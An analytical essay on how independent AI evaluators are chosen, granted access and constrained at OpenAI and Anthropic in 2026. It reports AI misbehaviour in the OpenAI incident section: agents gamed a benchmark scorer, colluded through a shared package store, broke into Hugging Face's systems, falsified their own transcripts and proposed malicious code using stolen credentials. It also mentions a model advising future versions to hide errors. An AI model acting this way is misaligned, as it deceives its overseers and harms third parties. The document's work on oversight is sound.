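The same few organisations appear repeatedly in system cards. Apollo and AISI tested Astra's behaviour for OpenAI. In February 2026, Anthropic listed both, along with Andon Labs, as outside testers of a Claude model's behaviour. Apollo also tested GPT-5.5 for deliberate underperformance, and AISI ran cyber tests on Claude Opus 5 and on OpenAI's models. METR tested Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic said the results were consistent with its own view that the model was still much less capable than the company's engineers at AI research.

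This repetition is not surprising, because the field has so few full-time specialists. It matters because a developer that wants a second evaluator for a difficult topic may have only one or two organisations to choose from, and these are not always separate. METR, for instance, is partnering with AISI. The partnership may improve both organisations' work, but it makes METR a less independent second opinion on AISI's results.

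Evaluators and developers also share methods. AISI's simulated attacks ran on a version of Petri, a testing tool that Anthropic uses on its own models. OpenAI and Anthropic both use the cyber benchmarks ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and Anthropic recently added CyScenarioBench, which Irregular used on Astra. Shared benchmarks let people compare models, but they also spread errors. OpenAI believes Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench may be too high because the model's training data included old vulnerabilities. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead exploited a different one from memory. Any other model trained on the same public information could get an inflated score for the same reason, whoever ran the test.

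AI evaluators therefore share tools and clients, as well as facing the same hard problems, such as models that recognise when they are being tested. Their failures are likely to be more correlated than those of the programs students wrote in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

A shared contractor can also spread practical mistakes. Irregular ran cyber tests for several developers in 2026, so a weakness in how it sets up or isolates those tests can affect several clients. A client may not notice, because it sees only its own results. Setting up such tests safely is difficult even for a government institute. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents had behaved in unsanctioned ways during its own cyber tests, and it has since changed the security of its evaluations. Using two contractors with separate systems would make one mistake less likely to affect every developer, but both systems would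 need to be secured.

### The case for dividing the work

Most developers assign different tests to different evaluators, with good reason. A virologist can tell whether a model's advice would work in a laboratory but may not know how to design a test for deception, and an expert in deception would be a poor judge of the virology. SecureBio's reviewers gave full marks to one of Astra's attempts to evade the screening of ordered DNA, then raised doubts about whether the method would work in practice. A general AI evaluator could have recorded the score and missed the reasons for doubt. Asking Apollo to repeat SecureBio's work would have added a second signature but little scrutiny, as with Denmark's "lunch auditors".

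Evaluators also have little time. Apollo had three days, and AISI did not complete its tests of whether Astra could evade monitors while using tools. If developers keep the release date fixed, checking one topic twice can leave another unchecked.

In a simple model, two equally skilled evaluators have three days each to cover two topics. An evaluator who works on a topic for t days finds a flaw with probability 1 − e^(−t/3). They can take one topic each, or both can spend a day and a half on each topic. As in the earlier example, each evaluator has an independent 0.2 chance of being captured, and a captured evaluator reports nothing.

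| | Chance of finding a given flaw, one topic each | Chance of finding it, both cover both topics |
|---|---|---|
| No preparation needed | 51% | 53% |
| Half a day's preparation per topic | 45% | 40% |

If evaluators need no time to prepare, having them all test the same topics is slightly better than dividing the topics among them, because overlap protects against capture. But if each evaluator needs half a day per topic to learn the system and build tests, dividing the topics is better. Real evaluators also differ in skill, which further favours division. Longer testing periods favour overlap, since preparation takes a smaller share of the time.

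Overlapping tests also give more people access to dangerous material. SecureBio worked with a version of Astra that lacked the usual refusals on biology, and Irregular now knows about unpatched flaws in widely used software. Giving a second organisation the same access would increase the risk of a leak, and each additional cyber test would be another chance for an agent to reach systems it should not.

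These costs are highest for capability tests that need unrestricted models and lowest for checks of existing work. A second evaluator could rescore a sample of the first one's runs without access to the model, much as French auditors read each other's files. It could find runs that the first evaluator scored too generously, but not scenarios that the first failed to consider. For Astra, a second set of runs would have been most valuable for cyber ability, where the classification was most serious and the one outside evaluator saw less than OpenAI did. Automated AI research had no outside evaluator, so it needed a first before a second.

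## OpenAI: one incident investigation, then four evaluators

In July 2026 OpenAI needed an account of what its agents had done after they broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. Three outside researchers wrote a report on the attack, and OpenAI wrote its own. In November OpenAI agreed to let four organisations study its internal models for longer, but critics objected that it had promised evaluators much more access.

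### What the agents did

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw. Its developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be broken into that way. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

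The agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts, which record each agent's actions and reasoning, to check that they had used the intended flaw. Although OpenAI had not set up any such check, some agents learned to falsify their transcripts, so that the record showed one command while the agent ran another. The researchers found clear signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the cases they saw were small tests, but they could not rule out subtler cases.

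### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist, as Wijk and colleagues note, but he took part as a METR contractor. The three worked as one team with the same data and wrote one report. The team came from two organisations but provided only one outside check, without the cross-review of a joint audit.

The team had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. OpenAI invited it back twice after it raised questions about the data.

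| Visit in 2026 | Transcripts available | Limit on AI analysis, in tokens (short pieces of text) per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 285, selected by OpenAI | 40 million |
| 5–6 August | The same set | 180 million |
| 15–16 August | A further set of 1,196, partly overlapping with the earlier one | 400 million |

OpenAI had assembled the original set by searching for signs of the break-in. The later set came from a simpler search for every agent that had used the main message board. To test how complete the later set was, the team took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. The team concluded that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, the team would have seen little more than a fifth of the transcripts it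 eventually reviewed.

The team could not run the internal model behind about 95 percent of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. The team could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself. It spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR accepts free model credits for such work, and this time they were worth roughly $400,000.

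### What OpenAI kept out of the report

The investigation covered seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was reasonable, and the answer was largely yes, but asking it also suited OpenAI because it directed some attention away from the models.

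The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate. OpenAI also chose the period to be covered, 26 June to 13 July. The outside report does not cover two things OpenAI had said in a talk at the Black Hat security conference: that agents had used unapproved message boards in training since May, and that they continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July.

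OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. The team's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the team paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details about how it had trained and used the main model. Like METR's report in May, this one states that no unmarked redaction removed anything important to the conclusions. In response to OpenAI's comments on the draft, the team made corrections and revised the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone.

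In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies. They knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. This affected some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

This is a rare first-hand account of the pressure that comes from needing access. Readers can allow for that pressure because the team disclosed it, but they cannot tell which sentences it changed. A second evaluator would not necessarily have been freer, because any organisation that wants developers to keep inviting outsiders has the same reason to be tactful. An investigator with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

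### Investigating agents with the same company's model

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the team relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search and summarise them. About 5 percent of the agents involved in the attack had also run on Sol. The analysis came to well over a thousand pages. The team checked what they could, but often had to trust the agents' judgement.

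Some of the mistakes were serious. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that the code was malicious. The team had another analysis agent review the case, and it suggested that the summary might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the action. The second review was further from the right answer than the first, which is the kind of correlated failure one would expect from two reviewers with the same training.

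The team did not notice Sol deliberately misleading it, but could not rule this out. It also thought an investigation of this size would have been impossible in the time available without AI. Greenblatt, quoted by Mother Jones, said the analysis agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

### What a second outside report could have added

OpenAI published the findings of its internal investigation on the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI's report drew partly on the outside team's work, and the outside team relied on OpenAI's data, so matching findings are weak confirmation. The outside team did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and its agreement with OpenAI did not cover checking the company's claims.

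The two accounts also cover different parts of the incident. The outside report is strongest on how the agents reasoned and cooperated between 7 and 13 July. It repeats, without confirming, OpenAI's statements about what happened inside the company's systems before and after that week. The attack's end date is better supported, because OpenAI put the last meaningful attack on 13 July, Hugging Face reported cutting off access then, and the transcripts match that date.

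A separate team could have helped to estimate how much the investigation missed. The researchers know that their search for falsified transcripts overlooked some cases. Suppose a second team had searched the same transcripts and found 90 cases, including 72 of the 96 already known. It would have found 75 percent of the known cases. If it was equally good at finding the others, its 90 cases would be 75 percent of the total, which would therefore be

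90 / 0.75 = 120.

Together the teams would have found 96 + 90 − 72 = 114 cases, leaving about six that both had missed.

This calculation requires the searches to be independent. If both teams had used Sol, they might have found almost the same cases, with 88 in common. The estimated total would then be about 98, the number they had already found, even if both had overlooked dozens of subtler cases. A second team would have been most useful if it had used a different company's model and its own way of selecting transcripts.

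A second evaluator would also have needed broader access, because the same data, dates and redactions would have left open the questions that OpenAI excluded. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation requires running all the models involved, trying to reproduce the behaviour, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar incidents. Researchers could go further by removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes.

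### A parallel review with stricter terms

METR and Redwood were already conducting another review at OpenAI when the Hugging Face investigation began. From 21 July to 11 August, each organisation had one researcher examining the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but that OpenAI had someone accompany them on site and the devices they used could not leave the building.

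OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so, although they could in the Hugging Face report. As with withheld credit ratings, readers can account for missing information only if they know it is missing.

The two organisations expected more openness in future, but the negotiations were difficult. Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both OpenAI and Anthropic wanted strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. OpenAI had said in September that assessors should have "editorial independence". It told Reuters it was not seeking approval over whole reports, and that its standard practice let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. The monitoring review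 had not followed that practice.

The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion would have barred evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This might make evaluators at different companies less likely to fail together, since fewer of them would share staff and methods. But it would also make each evaluator more dependent on one client, and remove the protection that METR had in May when it reported on four developers at once.

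### The four agreements of 16 November

OpenAI chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for its first round of embedded evaluations. It promised them access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

Apollo has the most detailed agreement. Six of its researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. The question is not hypothetical. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions earlier findings by OpenAI that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol left notes advising future versions to hide errors from users. Apollo will test four claims:

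- training did not reward subversion
- demanding tests do not bring it out
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

For this, Apollo gets selected models, some of them unfinished, and data from training runs, including the models' reasoning and the rewards they received. Access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not simply because it is unfavourable.

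Apollo will publish two reports with its own conclusions. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The terms that Mowshowitz quotes are stricter about interviews, and let Apollo publish what an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence, such as the system's logs. Without either, Apollo could report OpenAI's refusal to confirm it and how that limited the conclusions, but not what the engineer had said.

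OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the researchers, the researchers must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It can question versions of the model saved during the run, read records of the model's attempts at tasks, and see what OpenAI's monitors flagged. METR decides what to investigate within that run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. OpenAI left the other terms to "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements", which Mother Jones criticises as undefined. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally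 agreed on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's late-training alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended. It gets the tests and their results, selected models, safety documents and access to researchers who can explain them. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organizations intend to do about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would get broader access and information on how test results affect release decisions.

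Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of the calculations inside a model to understand its behaviour. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff, although Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests some independence, but a company that might one day sell itself to its client has an unusually large financial reason to stay on good terms.

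### Where the assignments overlap

OpenAI did not give any two evaluators the same question. Several of the questions are close enough that one evaluator might notice another's mistake.

| Subject | Apollo | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in training | Did training reward subversion? | What misbehaviour occurred in the largest run? | | Help monitor and debug runs |
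| OpenAI's alignment tests | Do demanding tests bring out subversion? | What did existing tests miss in that run? | Are the tests good enough, and what do they leave out? | |
| Internal use | Have models attempted subversion? | | | |
| Monitoring | Would OpenAI detect the reasoning behind it? | Broader assessment, scope not settled | | |

The assessments of training offer the best chance of a second check. If METR found models hiding failures in the largest run, and Apollo concluded that training had not rewarded subversion, they would have to explain the difference. But OpenAI limits Apollo to selected models and periods, so the two assessments overlap only if OpenAI includes that run in Apollo's material. Giving both teams the same random sample of records from the run would make their findings directly comparable without requiring either to repeat the other's whole assessment.

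Transluce's work also affects Apollo's, because Apollo will use OpenAI's test results as evidence and Transluce examines whether those tests are any good. If Transluce finds that the tests miss an important kind of deception, Apollo should rely on them less. Apollo would need to learn of the findings in time, though, and the restriction on publishing results about internal models could prevent that.

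None of the four evaluators will assess whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which Mowshowitz considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. They are closer to researchers studying the company's models than to auditors examining the company.

### The promise of employee-like access

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with employee-like access. OpenAI linked the November agreements to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement it had signed in September. According to Mowshowitz, the company did not mention Altman's pledge.

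Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the scopes of the evaluations were very narrow and that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees. She argued that employees help evaluators notice what they have overlooked. None of the four has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the outside teams.

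These restrictions affect which evidence evaluators see. An employee who reads Slack can come across a complaint about a rushed safety test that no one would have thought to put in an official file, but an evaluator limited to approved documents and staff has to know to ask for it. Even a diligent second evaluator would not solve this if OpenAI gave both the same documents and witnesses.

The critics include three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed. The three regard the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge and argue that the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. Mowshowitz writes that all three had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report, and that the stated reason for their dismissal was that they had inappropriately shared information during an outside safety collaboration. He does not judge whether the dismissals were justified,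 but warns that they may discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators.

One of them, Mikita Balesni, says that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI for small improvements in access and scope. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise, and nobody had a good answer. A dismissed employee is not a neutral witness, but his account fits Reuters' reporting on the October negotiations.

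### Whether the access will grow

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the evaluators were getting deep access to some of OpenAI's most sensitive tools and models.

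OpenAI is right that the field has no agreed standard, but METR had made a detailed proposal in October. It recommended that evaluators of unreleased models ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than the one METR had proposed. The parties had to negotiate because there was no standard, but that doesn't explain why they settled on less than Altman had promised.

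There is some evidence that access can grow. During the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI extended access from two days to six, provided far more transcripts and raised the limit on AI analysis tenfold. It did this after the researchers pointed out gaps, so their critical draft led to more access. However, each extension was OpenAI's choice, and evaluators in the concurrent monitoring review had weaker rights to disclose redactions.

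OpenAI also has legitimate reasons not to open everything, because its Slack contains trade secrets and private conversations, and some evaluators work with its competitors. It could instead let evaluators pick employees at random from the relevant teams and speak to them without notifying managers. That would expose much less information than full access to Slack and would still prevent the company from choosing every witness.

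The promise of deeper access later also gives evaluators a reason to be careful about what they report now. Transluce hopes to return in 2027, METR is still negotiating its second assessment, and OpenAI says that more embedded work will follow. METR also has an existing relationship to protect, having evaluated OpenAI's models since GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI can read the first reports before deciding whom to invite back and on what terms. An evaluator on a pilot of six weeks or four months has no protection like a French auditor's six-year term. OpenAI could provide some by committing, before it sees the evaluators' conclusions, to another round with the same evaluators and at least the same access.

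## Anthropic: evaluators with different rights

Anthropic gives one evaluator, METR, much broader rights than OpenAI gave any of its four, and gives its other evaluators narrower rights. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff were working inside the company, with roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors and the right to publish without Anthropic's approval. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish, and Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluation. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025 and has sharply criticised two of them, so its record is some evidence of what happens when an evaluator disagrees with the company.

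### Three tiers of access

Anthropic is developing three tiers of outside evaluators, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may still require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge them in public. Evaluators in the third tier have similar publication rights, as well as access close to an employee's. METR is the only evaluator in this tier.

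The six METR staff have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. The evaluators are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged communications or the models' architecture. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it generally tries to share such details after an internal review when the stakes justify it.

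METR can publish findings on risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly that a redaction goes too far, without revealing the redacted material. In return, the six researchers on the team keep their work from other METR researchers, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also prevents colleagues from checking the team's reasoning.

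Anthropic had wanted more control, but a person familiar with the talks told Reuters that it had recently become more open in the negotiations. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. METR probably had a strong bargaining position, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised embedded evaluators a month earlier and few organisations could do the work. Newer evaluators have less leverage. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship between evaluators and the companies they assess as lopsided, with no uniform rules.

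Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but acknowledges that the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank does not choose its examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, also points out that large banks get rotating teams of examiners. He thinks six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with the company's internal documents.

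### The terms side by side

| | METR's embedded team | SecureBio | Faculty, owned by Accenture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | None, but METR gets free access to models | Not stated | Anthropic pays Accenture directly in the first phase |
| Access | Third tier, close to an employee's | First tier, limited to what Anthropic provides for the review | More limited than METR's |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 risk report | Model evaluations, simulated attacks, alignment and safeguards |
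| Publication | No veto, limited redactions | Needs Anthropic's approval | More limited than METR's |

Anthropic says new evaluators start with fewer rights so that they can show they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills and resources. The concern about secrets is reasonable. Even METR, which has handled confidential material for years, disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

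But the tiers also give a new evaluator a reason to please Anthropic. For example, Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review. Anthropic could weaken this incentive by setting the conditions for moving up a tier in advance and letting someone else decide whether an evaluator meets them.

The approval requirement does less harm when the public knows that a review is under way, just as issuers find it harder to hide a credit rating that investors know about. Anthropic has announced SecureBio's review, so people can notice if it is never published, but they can't tell whether SecureBio softened any criticism to get approval.

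### Money, shared methods and shared beliefs

Accenture has the most obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic pays it for the evaluation and also does other business with it. Anthropic earlier announced that the two had teamed up with Amazon's cloud business, AWS, to build products for companies. According to Clubic, Anthropic and Accenture each plan to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the kind of work that Faculty will do. Because this makes them partners in the same venture, a harsh evaluation could cost Accenture much more than its evaluation fee.

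Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, and it has a reputation to protect with its other clients. These protect its independence less if the managers responsible for the evaluation depend on the partnership for their own success. Anthropic's criteria for independent evaluators rule out financial dependence on the developer, but Anthropic still pays Accenture. Anthropic says government or a dedicated fund should eventually finance such work. That could remove the direct payment, but Accenture would still have its other business with Anthropic.

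METR is in a much better financial position. It takes no pay for risk assessments, and donors committed around $71 million to it in the six months before August 2026. The credits it received for the Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI were worth less than 1 percent of that. But METR uses the free access developers give it for research and engineering as well as evaluations, and donors may value METR partly because it has that access.

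*SecureBio*, hugobowne's summary of the organization's role in testing Claude Mythos Preview, lists several automated tests that SecureBio helped develop for Anthropic's assessment of biological risk, including one of whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the screening by gene synthesis companies. If Anthropic relied on the same tests in its August report, SecureBio is partly reviewing its own work, which is a separate problem from any financial one. It may be honest about the results and still overlook a weakness in the tests, just as an auditor who helped design a company's accounting system might overlook its faults.

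David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics consider METR insufficiently independent of Anthropic because both have close ties to the AI safety movement. Shared beliefs can lead two organisations to make the same mistakes even if neither pays the other. People who already expect AI to become dangerous may accept weak evidence of danger, wherever they work. METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic is evidence against simple capture, but an evaluator that criticises a company for underestimating danger could still share its basic assumptions about AI risk.

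### Reviews that leave a record of disagreement

METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report appeared in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe. METR (2025) agreed. It had received unredacted sample data from earlier alignment tests and internal evidence about whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed a danger threshold. It also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions that mattered most to its assessment, but could not publish the answers.

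Anthropic published METR's review together with an internal one. METR had seen an unredacted draft of the internal review, so the two were not independent. Reading the draft may have helped METR find problems, but it may also have drawn METR's attention to the same issues the internal reviewers considered.

In 2026 METR began publishing separate reviews of the original and revised versions when Anthropic planned to revise a report. For example, it reviewed the 11 February version of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and then a revised version that it received on 3 March. METR (2026) published both reviews, each with an appendix on how the two differed. Unlike a French joint audit report, the published reviews preserve criticism that the company has since addressed.

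METR's most critical review came in May 2026. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development in any field. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, and METR objected to the small sample, the crude answer options and how Anthropic had framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

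The size of the sample probably mattered more than the miscount. If ten people answer a survey and none says yes, the true share who would say yes could still be as high as 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If one of the ten answers was missing, the limit rises only to 28 percent. METR's more basic objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research long before it could do all of it.

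METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests, suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report. This was a real dissent, but easier for Anthropic to accept than a finding that the model was dangerous.

Anthropic planned changes to the public report in response. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) takes the expected changes into account but still finds the conclusion inadequately supported and repeats the criticism of the survey. METR had recommended larger and more detailed surveys, and evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

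METR kept its access despite its criticisms of Anthropic. It tested Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September, and the embedded team began work in October. Earlier in the year, METR had also published a post about vulnerabilities that one of its staff found during three weeks of testing Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. However, excluding the best-known evaluator after Amodei's promise would have been embarrassing, and a less prominent critic might not have the same protection.

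### The dispute over research speed

In November METR disagreed with Anthropic about something more consequential. Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez explains it as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to be monitoring everything that happens in its internal AI development and to have made its AI harder to steal. In its August risk report, the company said it did not believe its models had reached this threshold.

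METR examined Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and staff surveys, and it interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic therefore gave METR private access to much of the kind of evidence that METR had found missing from the February report.

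In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also said the public August report "overall understates" how much research was accelerating.

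METR estimated that by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. Scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Since this range includes 2, honest evaluators could disagree about whether Anthropic had reached the threshold. The answer also depends on whether all of the acceleration counts or only the part caused by AI, which METR's best guess is about 80 percent. On a simple reading, if the overall rate doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times its earlier level.

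Readers can check little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

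McCandlish also said that this study was separate from the embedded evaluators' work. The embedded team has stronger publication rights, but those rights might not have made much difference here, because even a narrow category of redactions can cover the most important evidence. Anthropic considers details of training and computing power to be trade secrets, and these are among the facts that would explain why its research is speeding up.

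A second evaluator with the same access would be valuable here. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its view of what might slow progress changed several times as it received more information. Another team could analyse the same data, reach its own estimate before seeing METR's, and publish only that estimate and how confident it was. The public would learn, without seeing the evidence, whether the two groups interpreted it in the same way. The drawback is that more people would know Anthropic's secrets.

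METR's conclusions were partly welcome to Anthropic. They suggested that the company had underestimated how close it was to its own threshold, but they also supported Amodei's argument that AI development was moving too fast. Anthropic was preparing to go public that month, and some investors may have liked to hear that its models were improving twice as fast. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The vulnerabilities METR found in Anthropic's monitoring are a better test of METR's independence because they offered the company no similar advantage.

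Anthropic still decides whether it has crossed the threshold. McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood under its safety policy and what new security measures it would take. In late November, METR's list of posts included reviews of two sections of the August report, published on 20 October and 5 November, but no report identified as the embedded team's work, so the right to publish without a veto had not yet been tested publicly.

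### A strict evaluator beside a lenient one

METR's presence could discourage Faculty from being too lenient. Both may examine whether Anthropic's models behave as intended, so METR might expose a problem that Faculty had missed or played down. Accenture would not want its other clients to see that. Anthropic would also take a risk by citing a favourable report from Faculty that METR might soon contradict.

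One evaluator can discipline another only if both examine the same claim about the same model and both publish their conclusions. Anthropic has not committed to either. METR, for example, cannot discipline SecureBio unless it also studies biological risk. And if Faculty needs Anthropic's approval to publish, Anthropic could release Faculty's favourable reports and keep the others private.

A lenient evaluator can even weaken the effect of a strict one. Suppose a strict evaluator has a 0.1 chance of being captured and a lenient one a 0.4 chance, and these are independent. If the model has a serious flaw, both report favourably with probability 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. If readers take any objection seriously, the second evaluator therefore improves on the 0.1 chance that the strict one alone would miss the flaw. But at least one of the two reports favourably with probability

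1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46.

If Anthropic can reassure the public by citing whichever evaluator it prefers, the flaw is more than four times as likely to get past review as with the strict evaluator alone.

The strict evaluator may also become more lenient to keep its place, as credit rating agencies did when issuers could take their business elsewhere. METR has no fees to lose to Faculty, but it could lose access. Anthropic is already talking to several other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face, and could give the next sensitive assignment to one that has objected less. Having more candidates would make Anthropic less dependent on METR. That would help the public if METR made mistakes, but it would also make it easier for Anthropic to replace METR after an unwelcome report.

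## Who answers when several evaluators were involved

When several evaluators have approved a set of accounts or an AI model that turns out to be badly flawed, each can say that finding the flaw was someone else's job. Critics often say that using several evaluators diffuses responsibility, which can mean three things. Each evaluator may try less hard because others share the work, a gap between two evaluators' scopes may go unchecked, or the fault may be impossible to trace to anyone, so that nobody can be punished.

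### Trying less hard in a group

The economic models of free-riding assume that evaluators compare the cost of extra work with what it saves them. Experiments suggest that people also ease off when they have no money at stake. Early in the twentieth century, Ringelmann found that eight people pulling a rope together managed only 49 percent of the combined force they could exert separately. Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, looked for the same effect in a different task.

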